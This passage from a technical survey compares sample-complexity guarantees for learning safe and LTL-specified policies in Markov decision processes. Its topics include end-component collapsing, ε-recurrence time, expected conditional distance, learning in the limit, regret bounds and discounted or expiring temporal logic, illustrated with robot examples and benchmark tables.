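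The same thing can happen in any end component, since the agent can stay inside one forever. In an example by Palasamudram and colleagues, the agent reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise enters a pair of states that lead only to each other. The true value is 1/2, but U stays at 1.

Collapsing each end component into a single state solves this problem. If the component contains no target, actions that stay inside it get a value of 0, and actions that lead out keep their estimates. The value of the merged state is the value of its best exit, because the agent can move within the component until it reaches that exit. The pair of states in the example has no exit, so both of its estimates become 0, and U in the starting state falls to 0.5.

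Collapsing a component is a mistake if an action that seems to stay inside it has a small chance of leaving. The learner therefore needs p_min, a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, to know how many samples to take. It collapses a component only after trying each such action at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − p_min) times without seeing an exit, which limits the chance of missing an action's exit to at most δ.

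Without a generative model, reaching a state can take far more samples than testing it. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that a single run includes any given transition with probability at least (μp_min/A)ˢ, where μ is the share of steps at which the agent acts at random, p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability, A is the number of actions and the exponent is the number of states. For 12 states, two actions, μ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.02, this bound is 10⁻³⁶. Typical environments are much easier than this worst case, so the algorithm can be practical even though the worst-case sample count is too large to be useful.

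### From reaching a target to avoiding failure

For any fixed policy, the probability of never failing is 1 minus the probability of reaching a failure state. If the probability of failure lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the probability of never failing lies between 0.97 and 0.99. The learning algorithm must also take the smallest value over all actions in step 3 instead of the largest, because maximising the probability of reaching a failure state would produce the most dangerous policy. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues also covers stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to avoid it. If only the second player has choices, the game is a safety problem.

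A designer can also reduce omega-regular objectives to reachability. If the robot can never leave a failure state, the target for "never fail" consists of the end components without failure states. The algorithm collapses these components as before but gives them a value of 1.

The guarantee then depends on identifying these components correctly. If p_min is at least 0.01, the patrol robot must complete 299 trips on the short route without a fall before it can classify that loop as safe with at most a 5% chance of error. The actual risk of a fall is 2% per trip, so the robot has a 99.8% chance of falling at least once in 299 trips.

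### Knowing which transitions are possible

An engineer may know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. If some policy avoids failure with certainty, a search of the transition graph can then find it without sampling. In the example with two rooms, the graph has an arrow to the destroyed state from the room that can destroy the robot, but not from the other.

Knowing the graph is not enough when every policy carries some risk. Suppose a lobby has two levers. Each pull of the good lever opens the door to the dock with probability 0.9p and the door to the stairwell with probability 0.1p, and otherwise does nothing. The bad lever has these probabilities reversed. In another building, the levers are swapped. Both buildings have the same graph, but the best policy for one building succeeds only 10% of the time in the other. As in the two-door problem, a learner cannot tell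 the buildings apart until a door opens, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every p. The graph only lets the learner recognise when it has enough data.

Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm for LTL uses both the graph and the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before a run settles into its long-run behavior. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh use a version for average rewards, which measures how long a policy takes to come within ε of its limit average. In the lever example, the mixing time is proportional to 1/p, so it provides the information missing from the graph. Kueffner and colleagues object that the mixing time is as hard to compute as the value the learner is trying to find. An upper bound on the mixing time based only on the size of the MDP is exponential, which again leads to enormous sample counts.

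The graph is easier to obtain. Kueffner and colleagues note that engineers may know that a component can fail without knowing how often it does. A learner that knows p_min can also work out the graph from samples. Once its cautious estimates of the probabilities of an action's observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, any unseen outcome would have a probability below p_min, so the learner can conclude that there are none. But a graph drawn by hand has to be complete, since a single missing arrow can change the best probability of survival from 0 to 1.

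### The epsilon-recurrence time

LTL objectives have no reward whose average could converge, so Perez and colleagues measure time differently. Under a fixed memoryless policy, every run eventually enters a group of states that it cannot leave and within which it can reach any state from any other. The ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of such a group twice. Such a run has already repeated every state that it will keep visiting forever. For an MDP, the ε-recurrence time is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless policies.

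For the one-trip staircase robot, T is 11 because the long route takes ten steps to the dock, and the robot is in the dock again one step later. Making a fall less likely doesn't change T, because the short route ends the trip after one step whether or not the robot falls.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, takes S, A, T, ε and δ as inputs.

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats a state-action pair as known after k tries.
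2. It builds a model that uses the observed frequencies for known pairs. In the model, every unknown pair leads to guaranteed success.
3. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps from the starting state. The optimistic treatment of unknown pairs draws the agent towards them.
4. It stops when every pair that the policy can encounter within T steps is known.

The number of tries per pair is

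k = S²T² · ln(2SA/δ) / (2ε²),

which makes each estimated probability accurate to within ε/(ST). The final policy is then within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Perez and colleagues also prove that the algorithm follows a policy more than 9ε below optimal for at most about S³AT³/ε⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The theorem applies directly to safety, because "never fail" is an omega-regular objective.

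This algorithm can handle rare dangers as long as T is correct. By the definition of recurrence time, a policy that is certain to fail eventually must fail within T steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

An engineer who knows only p_min can use the upper limit

T ≤ 2S · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_minˢ),

where the exponent is again the number of states. For the staircase robot, with S = 12, p_min = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, this limit is about 2 × 10²², compared with a true value of 11. The theorem is therefore useful mainly to someone who has a better estimate of T, for example from the physical design of the system.

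Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm in a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to visit two cells infinitely often. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with a recurrence time of 19. For ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, the formula requires about 71 million tries for each of the 48 state-action pairs. The run took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, although the theorem guaranteed only a value within 0.3 of the best. In a second test, on a chain of eight states with 20 runs for each value of k, a much smaller k was usually enough.

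### Expected conditional distance

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, define the expected conditional distance of a policy, which measures only how long success takes. It is the average number of steps the policy needs to reach the target, with runs that never reach it counted as 0. For the staircase robot, this distance is 10 on the long route and 0.98 on the short one. The distance of an MDP is the smallest distance of any optimal policy.

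The user supplies a limit ℓ, and the learner has to come within ε of the best policy whose distance is at most ℓ. If ℓ is at least the distance of the MDP, this means coming within ε of the best policy overall. If ℓ is too small, the guarantee still holds but covers fewer policies. With ℓ = 5, for example, the staircase robot can take the long route in at most about 45% of runs, and the best allowed probability of docking is 0.989 instead of 1. Supplying ℓ has an advantage over supplying p_min, because a wrong value of p_min makes the guarantee false.

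The algorithm first explores every state that, according to its current model, it can reach within 6ℓ/ε steps with probability at least ε/(7S). In each of these states, it tries every action a number of times proportional to (S⁴ℓ²/ε⁴) · log(S²A/δ). It then computes the best policy for the resulting model over 4ℓ/ε steps, while keeping track of how much of the allowed distance remains. Stopping there misses few successful runs, because if successful runs contribute at most ℓ steps on average, at most a fraction ε/4 of all runs can succeed after more than 4ℓ/ε steps.

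The expected number of samples grows polynomially, as S⁶Aℓ³/ε⁶ up to logarithmic factors, but is far from practical. For the staircase robot with ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.05, S⁴ℓ²/ε⁴ is already about 3 × 10¹¹ for each action in each state. Svoboda and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

They also prove that some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. Suppose the agent needs about ℓ steps on average to get from the start to a fork, where one action leads to the target and the other to a dead end. Until it reaches the fork, it can only guess which action is right. With probability at least δ, any algorithm outputs at least (1 − 2δ)(ℓ − 2)/2 bad policies. This holds even if the learner knows which states are connected, as long as it does not know which action makes which connection.

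The distance can be very large even when no transition is rare. For example, in a corridor of 20 positions, each step might succeed with probability 1/2 and otherwise send the agent back to the start. Here p_min is 1/2, but the agent takes about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the end. A learner that always has to begin at the start may therefore learn slowly even when p_min is large.

### Adapting the distance to safety

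Svoboda and colleagues leave safety to future work. Replacing the target with the failure states does not work, because the safest policy may never fail, and its distance is then 0 however dangerous the other policies are. To detect those dangers, the learner needs to know how long failures take to occur under every policy it might choose.

Suppose that, under every deterministic memoryless policy, the runs that fail take at most ℓ steps on average to do so. A three-part argument then gives a PAC guarantee for safety for a learner with a generative model.

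1. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of the runs that fail do so after H = ℓ/ε steps. The probability of failing within H steps is therefore within ε of the probability of ever failing.
2. The learner estimates each transition probability to within 2ε/(SH). For every policy, the model's probability of failing within H steps is then within ε of the true one.
3. The learner chooses the deterministic memoryless policy with the lowest probability of failing within H steps in the model. Its true probability of ever failing is at most 3ε above the best possible.

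By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes S³Aℓ² · ln(2S²A/δ)/(8ε⁴) samples. Finding the policy in step 3 needs no more samples, though it may take a lot of computation.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the distance to games between a player who wants to reach a target and one who wants to avoid it. In one example, the avoiding player can accept either an immediate 80% chance of reaching the target or a 0.1% chance at every step. The second option has a less than 10% chance of reaching the target within 100 steps, but is certain to reach it eventually. Several natural definitions of distance give at most 2 in this game, which is much too short to reveal the second option's long-run risk, while the paper's definition gives 1,001.

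Each strategy of the avoiding player has a shortest average time to the target among the opponent's best responses, counting only the runs that reach it. The distance is the largest of these times. If this distance is at most ℓ, two learners who do not share information can find near-optimal strategies with a number of samples that grows as S³Aℓ⁷/ε¹⁰, up to a logarithmic factor.

Asadi and colleagues state that this distance is finite in every game, but that is true only if the avoiding player's strategies are restricted. Otherwise, a player with a perfectly safe action could repeat it for any number of steps before taking a risk, so the average time would have no upper limit. Allowing only deterministic memoryless strategies, as in the three-step argument above, rules out this delay.

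### One leaking action under each measure

Perez and colleagues use a small example, adapted from Alur and colleagues, that makes the measures easy to compare. An agent must stay in its starting state forever. One action always keeps it there, while the other leads to a failure state with probability p at each step. The table uses ε = δ = 0.05.

| Measure | p = 0.01 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
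| Tries needed to rule out an unseen leak, given p_min | 299 | 3.0 million |
| Mixing time for average reward | 2,000 steps | 20 million steps |
| ε-recurrence time | 300 steps | 3.0 million steps |
| Average time to failure under the leaking action | 100 steps | 1 million steps |

All four numbers grow in proportion to 1/p, so in this example knowing any one of them gives the learner the same missing information. A learner that knows the graph needs no samples, because only one of the actions has an arrow to the failure state.

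In larger environments the measures can differ greatly. If the staircase robot's risk of falling were one in a million, p_min would be too, but the recurrence time would still be 11 and the distance of the long route still 10. In the 20-position corridor, p_min causes no difficulty but the distance is enormous. Measures of time therefore suit systems in which rare events have quick consequences, such as a fall that ends the trip. A fault that builds up unnoticed makes all the time measures large.

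### Getting more from the same samples

Most of these algorithms estimate transition probabilities, and recent work has reduced the number of samples needed. Kueffner and colleagues describe a statistical error in many existing methods, which collect some data, compute confidence intervals, and repeat until the result is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, but an algorithm that checks repeatedly may stop when chance has made the interval look precise enough. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for the standard types of interval, there are transition probabilities for which an endless series of checks is certain to produce at least one wrong interval if δ is small enough.

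They list ω-PAC among the affected methods, but the objection does not seem to apply to its theorem, which fixes k in advance and uses a pair's observed frequencies only after all k tries.

They solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the series continues. The learner can therefore check the data after every sample and stop at any time. The intervals are only slightly wider than ordinary ones. After t samples, the width of an ordinary interval is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/t), and the best confidence sequences only add a log log t term to log(1/δ). Their most efficient method directly tests which average values of the next state are compatible with the data, without estimating individual probabilities.

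One study compared 20 methods on standard benchmarks with known graphs, running each combination ten times. Its best method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method was best on a given benchmark. A corrected version of the 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues needed 50 times as many. Part of this difference comes from better settings, since the best variant of the conventional approach needed only 5.9 times as many.

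Knowing how transitions are related also reduces the number of samples needed. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the engineer knows the weights v₁ and v₂ but not the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Each confidence interval for a transition restricts the possible values of θ₁ and θ₂. Together, these restrictions narrow the intervals for all transitions, including those the rover has never tried.

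In a rover model with 191,868 states, Schnitzer and colleagues used 100,000 sampled runs to bound the probability that the best policy completes its mission. Ordinary intervals placed it between 0 and 0.797. With the formulas, the same data narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515, at a confidence level of 99.9%. When the learner also chose which data to collect, the approach reached the same guaranteed performance with as few as a tenth of the runs.

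These gains depend on the formulas being correct. If no values of θ₁ and θ₂ fit all the intervals, the engineer has evidence that the formulas are wrong, because correct formulas would produce this result with probability at most δ. But wrong formulas can still fit the data by chance, and the resulting guarantee would then be unjustified.

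## What can be guaranteed when nothing is known about the environment?

If an engineer has no lower bound on the transition probabilities, no estimate of how long failures take and no map of the possible transitions, no PAC guarantee exists for "never fall". A learner can still be certain to find an optimal policy eventually, a weaker guarantee called learning in the limit. In 2021, Alur and colleagues knew of no algorithm that provided this guarantee for LTL and no proof that one was impossible, but researchers have since found two such algorithms.

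In the example with two rooms, one of which has a hidden fault, a learner can succeed in the limit. The learner tests both rooms in turn, replaces the robot after each failure, and recommends the room with fewer failures so far. The first failure comes after 1/p tests of the faulty room on average. Every later recommendation is correct, because the safe room never fails. This works for any p above zero, but an engineer who does not know p cannot tell whether the first failure will take a hundred tests or a hundred million.

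### Why the learner cannot tell when to stop

A PAC guarantee fixes the number of samples in advance. A more flexible rule could make the stopping point depend on the data, for example by stopping at the first failure. That rule works if one room has a fault, but if both rooms are safe, sampling never stops.

No rule that always stops can be reliable. Suppose such a rule recommended a policy within ε of optimal with probability at least 0.9, for some ε below 1/2.

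1. Run it where neither room has a fault. Since it always stops, there is some n such that it stops within n steps with probability at least 0.9.
2. Choose p so small that (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.9, and consider the two environments in which one room has a fault with this probability.
3. No policy is within ε of optimal in both faulty environments. For at least one of them, the rule's fault-free run therefore ends within n steps in a bad recommendation with probability at least 0.45.
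4. In that faulty environment, every fault-free record of up to n steps is at least 0.9 times as likely as before. The rule therefore makes a bad recommendation there with probability at least 0.405, far above the permitted 0.1.

### Raising the discount factor step by step

The first algorithm to learn LTL objectives in the limit relies on Blackwell-optimal policies, which maximise discounted reward for every γ above some threshold below 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy because the value of each deterministic memoryless policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of any two are either always equal or cross finitely many times. There are finitely many of these policies, so their ranking stays the same once γ is above the last crossing.

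Multiplying the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, which approaches the limit average as γ approaches 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ above some threshold, therefore also has the highest limit-average reward. A learner that knew the threshold could solve a single discounted problem, but the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

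The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves an endless series of discounted problems instead. At stage k, it runs any PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

γ = 1 − 1/k, ε = 1/k and δ = 1/k².

Le and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy has the highest possible limit-average reward. The first of the proof's two parts concerns stages at which the PAC algorithm succeeds.

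1. Let Δ be the difference in limit average between the best deterministic memoryless policies and the next best.
2. Once γ is close enough to 1, every such policy's discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is within Δ/4 of its limit average.
3. The policy learned at stage k is within 1/k of the best discounted reward. Its limit average is therefore at most (1/k)·(1/k) + Δ/2 below the best.
4. Once 1/k² is at most Δ/4, this shortfall is at most 3Δ/4. No policy has a shortfall between 0 and Δ, so the learned policy is exactly optimal.

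The second part concerns stages at which the PAC algorithm fails. The expected number of such stages is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64. Because this expectation is finite, the number of failures is finite with probability 1, so the failures eventually stop. If δ were 1/k instead of 1/k², the sum would be infinite, and independent failures could continue forever.

The probability of any failure after stage K is less than 1/K, which bounds the risk of bad luck. But a successful stage can also produce a bad policy if γ is still too low, and that risk has no such bound. For example, suppose option A carries a single 1% risk at the start and option B carries a small risk at every step. Every successful stage selects A from stage 102 onwards if B fails once in 10,000 steps, but only from stage 10,102 onwards if B fails once in a million steps.

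Later stages need far more samples. The best PAC algorithms need about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples, which is SAk⁵ at stage k, so stage 102 alone would take about 10¹⁰ samples for each state-action pair. The proof would also work with a fixed error of 1, because the factor 1 − γ shrinks the error. This would reduce the count to about SAk³. Le and colleagues suggest reusing estimates from earlier stages, but they report no experiments.

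The result extends to LTL through their translation of LTL objectives into limit-average reward machines. The learner runs the same algorithm on the product of the environment and the machine. This shows that LTL objectives can be learned in the limit, which had been an open question. Earlier convergence proofs for average reward did not cover this case because they assumed, for example, that the agent can always return to any state. That assumption fails in the petrol-station product because the number of visits never decreases, so the agent cannot return to a state with a lower count.

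### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues do not use discounting. Their algorithm learns reachability objectives in stages of four steps each. At stage k, it sets the guessed minimum transition probability, the allowed error and the allowed chance of failure each to 1/2ᵏ.

1. The learner simulates many runs. At each step it usually takes an action that looked best at the previous stage, but with a fixed probability it picks one at random. A run ends at the target or when the agent appears to be stuck in a loop.
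2. It adds the observed transitions to a partial model of the environment and collapses each apparent loop into a single state. The guess of 1/2ᵏ determines how many tries without an exit are enough to treat a loop as closed.
3. It computes upper and lower bounds on the best probability of success by bounded value iteration. It restarts these bounds at every stage, so that mistakes based on an earlier guess do not carry over.
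4. It extracts a deterministic memoryless policy from the model.

Early guesses can be badly wrong. Suppose the patrol robot has a 2% risk of falling on each short trip, and the learner accepts a 5% chance of missing an exit. At stage 2 the learner assumes a minimum probability of 1/4, so it classifies the short route as safe after 11 trips without a fall, which the robot completes with probability 80%. At stage 6 the assumed minimum is 1/64, so the learner requires 191 trips without a fall, which the robot completes with probability 2%.

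The guess eventually drops below the true minimum. From then on, if each stage includes enough runs, its policy is within 1/2ᵏ of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The allowed error also eventually drops below the value gap, the difference in success probability between the best deterministic memoryless policies and the next best. A policy whose error is smaller than this gap is exactly optimal.

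The later of these two stages is the threshold for optimal policies. For the one-trip staircase robot, the minimum probability and the gap are both 0.02, so the threshold is stage 6. If the risk of falling were one in a million, the threshold would be stage 20. In other environments, the minimum probability and the gap can differ greatly. If a robot falls only after slipping 20 times in a row, each time with probability 1/2, the minimum probability is 1/2, but avoiding that route improves the success probability by only about one in a million.

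Beyond the threshold, stage k can still produce a suboptimal policy with probability up to 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages produce one. The theorem of Le and colleagues also gives exactly optimal policies from some stage onwards, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as convergence in value only and present their own result as stronger. The advantage of the newer analysis is that it expresses the threshold in terms of the minimum probability and the value gap, which makes it easier to see what causes a delay.

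A learner cannot compute the threshold, because both quantities depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues do prove a lower bound on the gap for environments with rational probabilities. Let D be the largest common denominator needed to write the probabilities of any one action as fractions. Two policies with different values then differ by at least

(2D)⁻²ˢᴬ · 2⁻²ˢ,

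where the exponents use the numbers of states and actions. The proof writes each value as a fraction with a bounded denominator, and two unequal fractions with denominators q and q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′). For the staircase robot, with D = 50, 12 states and two actions, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴. An engineer who relied on it would wait until stage 343 instead of stage 6, and would still need to know D.

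### What the benchmarks show

The number of runs that the proof requires is impractical. If r steps are enough to capture nearly all successes, each relevant action needs

32r² · ln(2/δ_P) / (ε² p²ʳ)

tries, where δ_P is the allowed chance of error for one transition and both ε and p are 1/2ᵏ. At stage 6 with r = 10, this exceeds 10⁴³. The implementation instead uses a number of runs that grows with k² and with the number of states discovered. It also ends a run if the agent finds no new state for a long time. The experiments therefore test a practical version of the algorithm, without the proven guarantee.

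The table gives the best possible probability of reaching the target, the learned policy's measured probability, and the stage and number of samples at which the policy settled.

| Benchmark | States | States seen | Best | Learned | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 272 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| CSMA | 1,038 | 93.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Firewire | 623 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
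| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Philosophers | 956 | 46.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 14.2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

The results are encouraging for large environments. In Rabin, the learner found a policy that reaches the target while seeing only 3.9% of the states. But most of these benchmarks can be solved without comparing probabilities. In six of them, some policy reaches the target with certainty, and a learner can find such a policy just by knowing which transitions are possible. In Zeroconf, the best probability is 0, so every policy is optimal. Only CSMA and Pacman require the learner to compare probabilities. They also needed the most samples, and Pacman was the last to settle.

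### Guarantees about the average policy

Regret measures the total loss during learning. If v* is the best possible probability of satisfying the specification and v₁, v₂ and so on are the values of the policies in successive episodes, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gives an algorithm for LTL whose regret grows as √K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret R(K)/K tends to 0. Unlike the two staged algorithms, it needs a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. It also needs resets.

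The core of the algorithm handles specifications of the form "reach the target without entering a forbidden state". In each episode, the learner finds the set of environments compatible with its data, picks the most favourable one and follows the best policy for it. If the agent enters a forbidden state, the learner sends it back to the start. The episode ends when the agent reaches the target or runs out of time. The time limit in episode k is just long enough that, in the favourable model, the agent runs out of time with probability at most 1/√k. Over K episodes, these probabilities add up to at most 2√K, and the losses from estimation errors also grow roughly as √K. For other LTL formulas, the algorithm first uses the known minimum probability to learn which transitions are possible, in a preliminary phase that the regret bound does not count.

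Palasamudram and colleagues object that such a guarantee allows a learner to use suboptimal policies infinitely often. For example, a learner could use a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal policy in the rest. Its regret after K episodes would be at most √K, so its average regret would tend to 0, but it would never stop using the useless policy. The objection is correct, but a regret bound does limit regret after finitely many episodes, which learning in the limit does not.

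That number is an average over the K policies, so an operator who deploys only the latest one cannot rely on it. The operator can instead pick one of the K policies at random and keep it, which makes the expected loss exactly R(K)/K. The bound is loose. For the staircase robot with δ = 0.1 and time limits of at most 11 steps, it guarantees an average regret below 0.01, with 80% confidence, only after about 5 × 10¹¹ episodes.

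In practice, learning can be much faster. Majumdar and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid with 17 states, where the agent had to reach a target without hitting a wall. Average regret over ten runs fell sharply within the first few episodes. In a smaller grid, it also fell faster than with ω-PAC, probably because ω-PAC collects a fixed number of samples before it updates its policy. In these tests, the researchers told their algorithm which transitions were possible. The grid was also relatively safe, because a failed move left the agent where it was instead of pushing it into a wall.

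### Certificates that may be empty

Another option is to stop when the budget runs out and report whatever error bound the data support. Yang calls this a best-effort guarantee and gives the 2019 algorithm of Ashok and colleagues as an example. It returns a policy and an error bound ε, but ε can be as large as 1, a bound that holds for any policy and so gives the operator no information.

If no minimum transition probability is known, that algorithm's upper estimate of the best success probability can stay at 1, but its lower estimate is valid in every environment. An operator who knows nothing about the transition probabilities can therefore certify that a policy reaches its target with at least a certain probability, but may be unable to show how much better another policy would be.

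The policy with the highest certificate is not always the best one. In the staircase example, the short route's lower estimate was 0.964 after 10,000 tries. After 10,000 tries of each action with no failures, the long route's lower estimate is only 0.849, because the margin of error applies to each of its ten steps. The long route's lower estimate becomes the higher of the two only after about half a million tries of each action.

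Without further knowledge, the lower estimate is useless for "never fail", because no amount of data rules out a tiny risk of failure at every step. The certified probability of never failing is therefore 0 for every policy, even a perfectly safe one.

### Deploying on a fixed date

An operator with a deadline can use a staged algorithm to propose a policy, but the proof does not quantify how good that policy is. A recommendation that has not changed for a long time is only weak evidence that the policy is good, as the two-room example shows. The guarantee is more useful if learning continues after deployment, as when a fleet of robots reports every fall and receives updated policies. The fleet then receives only finitely many bad updates, but some robots may fall before the last bad update.

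The operator can also test the proposed policy on new runs. If the staircase robot completes 10,000 independent trips on the long route without a fall, its probability of success on one trip is at least 99.97%, with 95% confidence. This bound is far better than the 0.849 above because the test evaluates whole trips instead of adding a margin for every step. The test needs no minimum probability or map and works for a policy from any source, but it does not show that the policy is optimal.

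For the patrol robot, the same test supports a lower bound on survival probability of 97% over the next 100 trips, but only 5% over the next 10,000.

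## Which weaker safety requirements can be learned in every environment?

An engineer who knows nothing about the environment can still get a PAC guarantee by weakening the safety requirement so that the distant future matters little or not at all. For example, the engineer can replace "never fail" with "do not fail in the next H steps", or let the requirement expire at a random time.

### Staying safe for H steps

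"Stay safe for H steps" is a finitary formula, so any PAC algorithm for episodes of length H can learn it. Each episode ends with a reward of 1 if the memory is still "clean", and 0 otherwise. The best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the policy must also keep track of that number.

The number of samples no longer depends on how rare the dangers are. A danger with probability p per step lowers the chance of surviving H steps by at most Hp. If p is below ε/H, overlooking the danger lowers that chance by at most ε. If p is at least ε/H, about (H/ε)·ln(1/δ) tries will reveal the danger with probability 1 − δ. In the example with two rooms, one with a hidden fault, 300,000 tests of one room are enough for H = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

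No algorithm can do much better. Suppose the fault destroys a robot that stays in the faulty room for H steps with probability just above 2ε. No policy is then within ε of optimal for both possible locations of the fault, and the argument used for the two-door problem gives a minimum of

N ≥ H · ln(1/(2δ)) / (−ln(1 − 2ε))

steps. This is about 114,000 steps in the same example, or 114 full periods of H steps. The minimum number of steps grows in proportion to H, but the number of periods stays the same.

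Published bounds for general environments usually count episodes, and the power of H depends on their assumptions. Steier reports a figure of SAH³/ε², which allows a reward of up to 1 at every step and transition probabilities that change from step to step. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives SAH²/ε² as the optimal bound for episodes of fixed length. One would expect changing transition probabilities to add the extra factor of H, because they give the learner H times as many unknowns to estimate, as Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) explain in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

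The remaining H² reflects a total reward that can be as large as H, whereas a survival reward never exceeds 1. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an earlier bound for total rewards of at most 1, in which H appears only as log³H. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed H altogether. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

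SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε

episodes. The second term makes this mainly a theoretical result. With 12 states, two actions and ε = 0.01, the first term is 240,000 and the second is about 3 × 10¹¹. The theorem also assumes nonnegative rewards that do not depend on the step number. It therefore covers "reach the dock within H steps", but not directly a survival reward that arrives only at step H. And even when H disappears from the number of episodes, each episode still takes H steps.

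### From one period to a service life

Suppose a robot following a policy survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999. Over 1,000 independent periods of this length, it survives them all with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To survive all million steps with probability 0.999, it would need a survival probability of about 0.999999 per period.

This calculation assumes that every period starts under the same conditions, which H-step safety does not ensure. A policy that is optimal for 1,000 steps may leave the robot toppling at the top of the staircase at step 1,000, because a fall at step 1,001 does not count. The designer can prevent this by requiring the robot to survive H steps and end at the dock. This requirement also depends only on the first H steps, so it is learnable. If the robot meets it with probability v, it completes n periods in a row with probability exactly vⁿ, because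 each period starts from the dock.

A fixed horizon works better for safety requirements than for recurring tasks. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* notes that, in the usual logic for finite runs, "infinitely often" and "eventually always" both mean only that a condition holds at the last step. A robot that must keep returning to its dock could then satisfy the formula by docking once, at the end.

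### Requirements that expire at random

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version of LTL in which operators such as "always" and "eventually" expire at random, with probability 1 − γ at each step. "Always safe" succeeds if the operator expires before the first failure. A run that first fails at step T therefore succeeds with probability 1 − γᵀ, and a run that never fails succeeds with probability 1.

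If a robot starts in a safe state and fails with probability p at each step, its chance of success is

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γp).

The table compares this value for γ = 0.99, where the operator lasts 100 steps on average, with two other ways of scoring the same robot.

| Risk of failure per step | Never fail | Expiring "always safe" | Safe for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
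| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9902 | 0.9900 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5025 | 0.3660 |

The value of "never fail" drops from 1 to 0 as soon as there is any risk, but the other two values change gradually, so a small error in an estimated probability has only a small effect on them. Littman and colleagues state that the sensitivity to such errors is at most 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The formula above gives a tighter limit. An error of η in p changes the value by at most ηγ/(1 − γ), which is 99η for the same γ.

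The expiring operators also avoid a problem with ordinary penalties. In another example from the same paper, an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state. One action leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise traps the agent in a bad state forever. The second action is better for every p below 1, because the first always enters a bad state.

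With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state produces the right choice if p is 0.1. If p is 0.3, no penalty size works, because the expected penalty from being trapped exceeds the penalty for one certain visit. An expiring "until" formula produces the right choice in both cases, because only the first visit to a bad state matters.

### Scoring runs with discounted LTL

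*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* criticises the 2017 language for leaving the meaning of nested operators unclear. It studies a related logic that gives each run a score between 0 and 1:

- "Eventually docked" scores γⁿ if the robot first docks at step n, and 0 if it never docks.
- "Always safe" scores 1 − γⁿ if the first failure is at step n, and 1 if there is no failure.
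- "Not" changes a score of x to 1 − x, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

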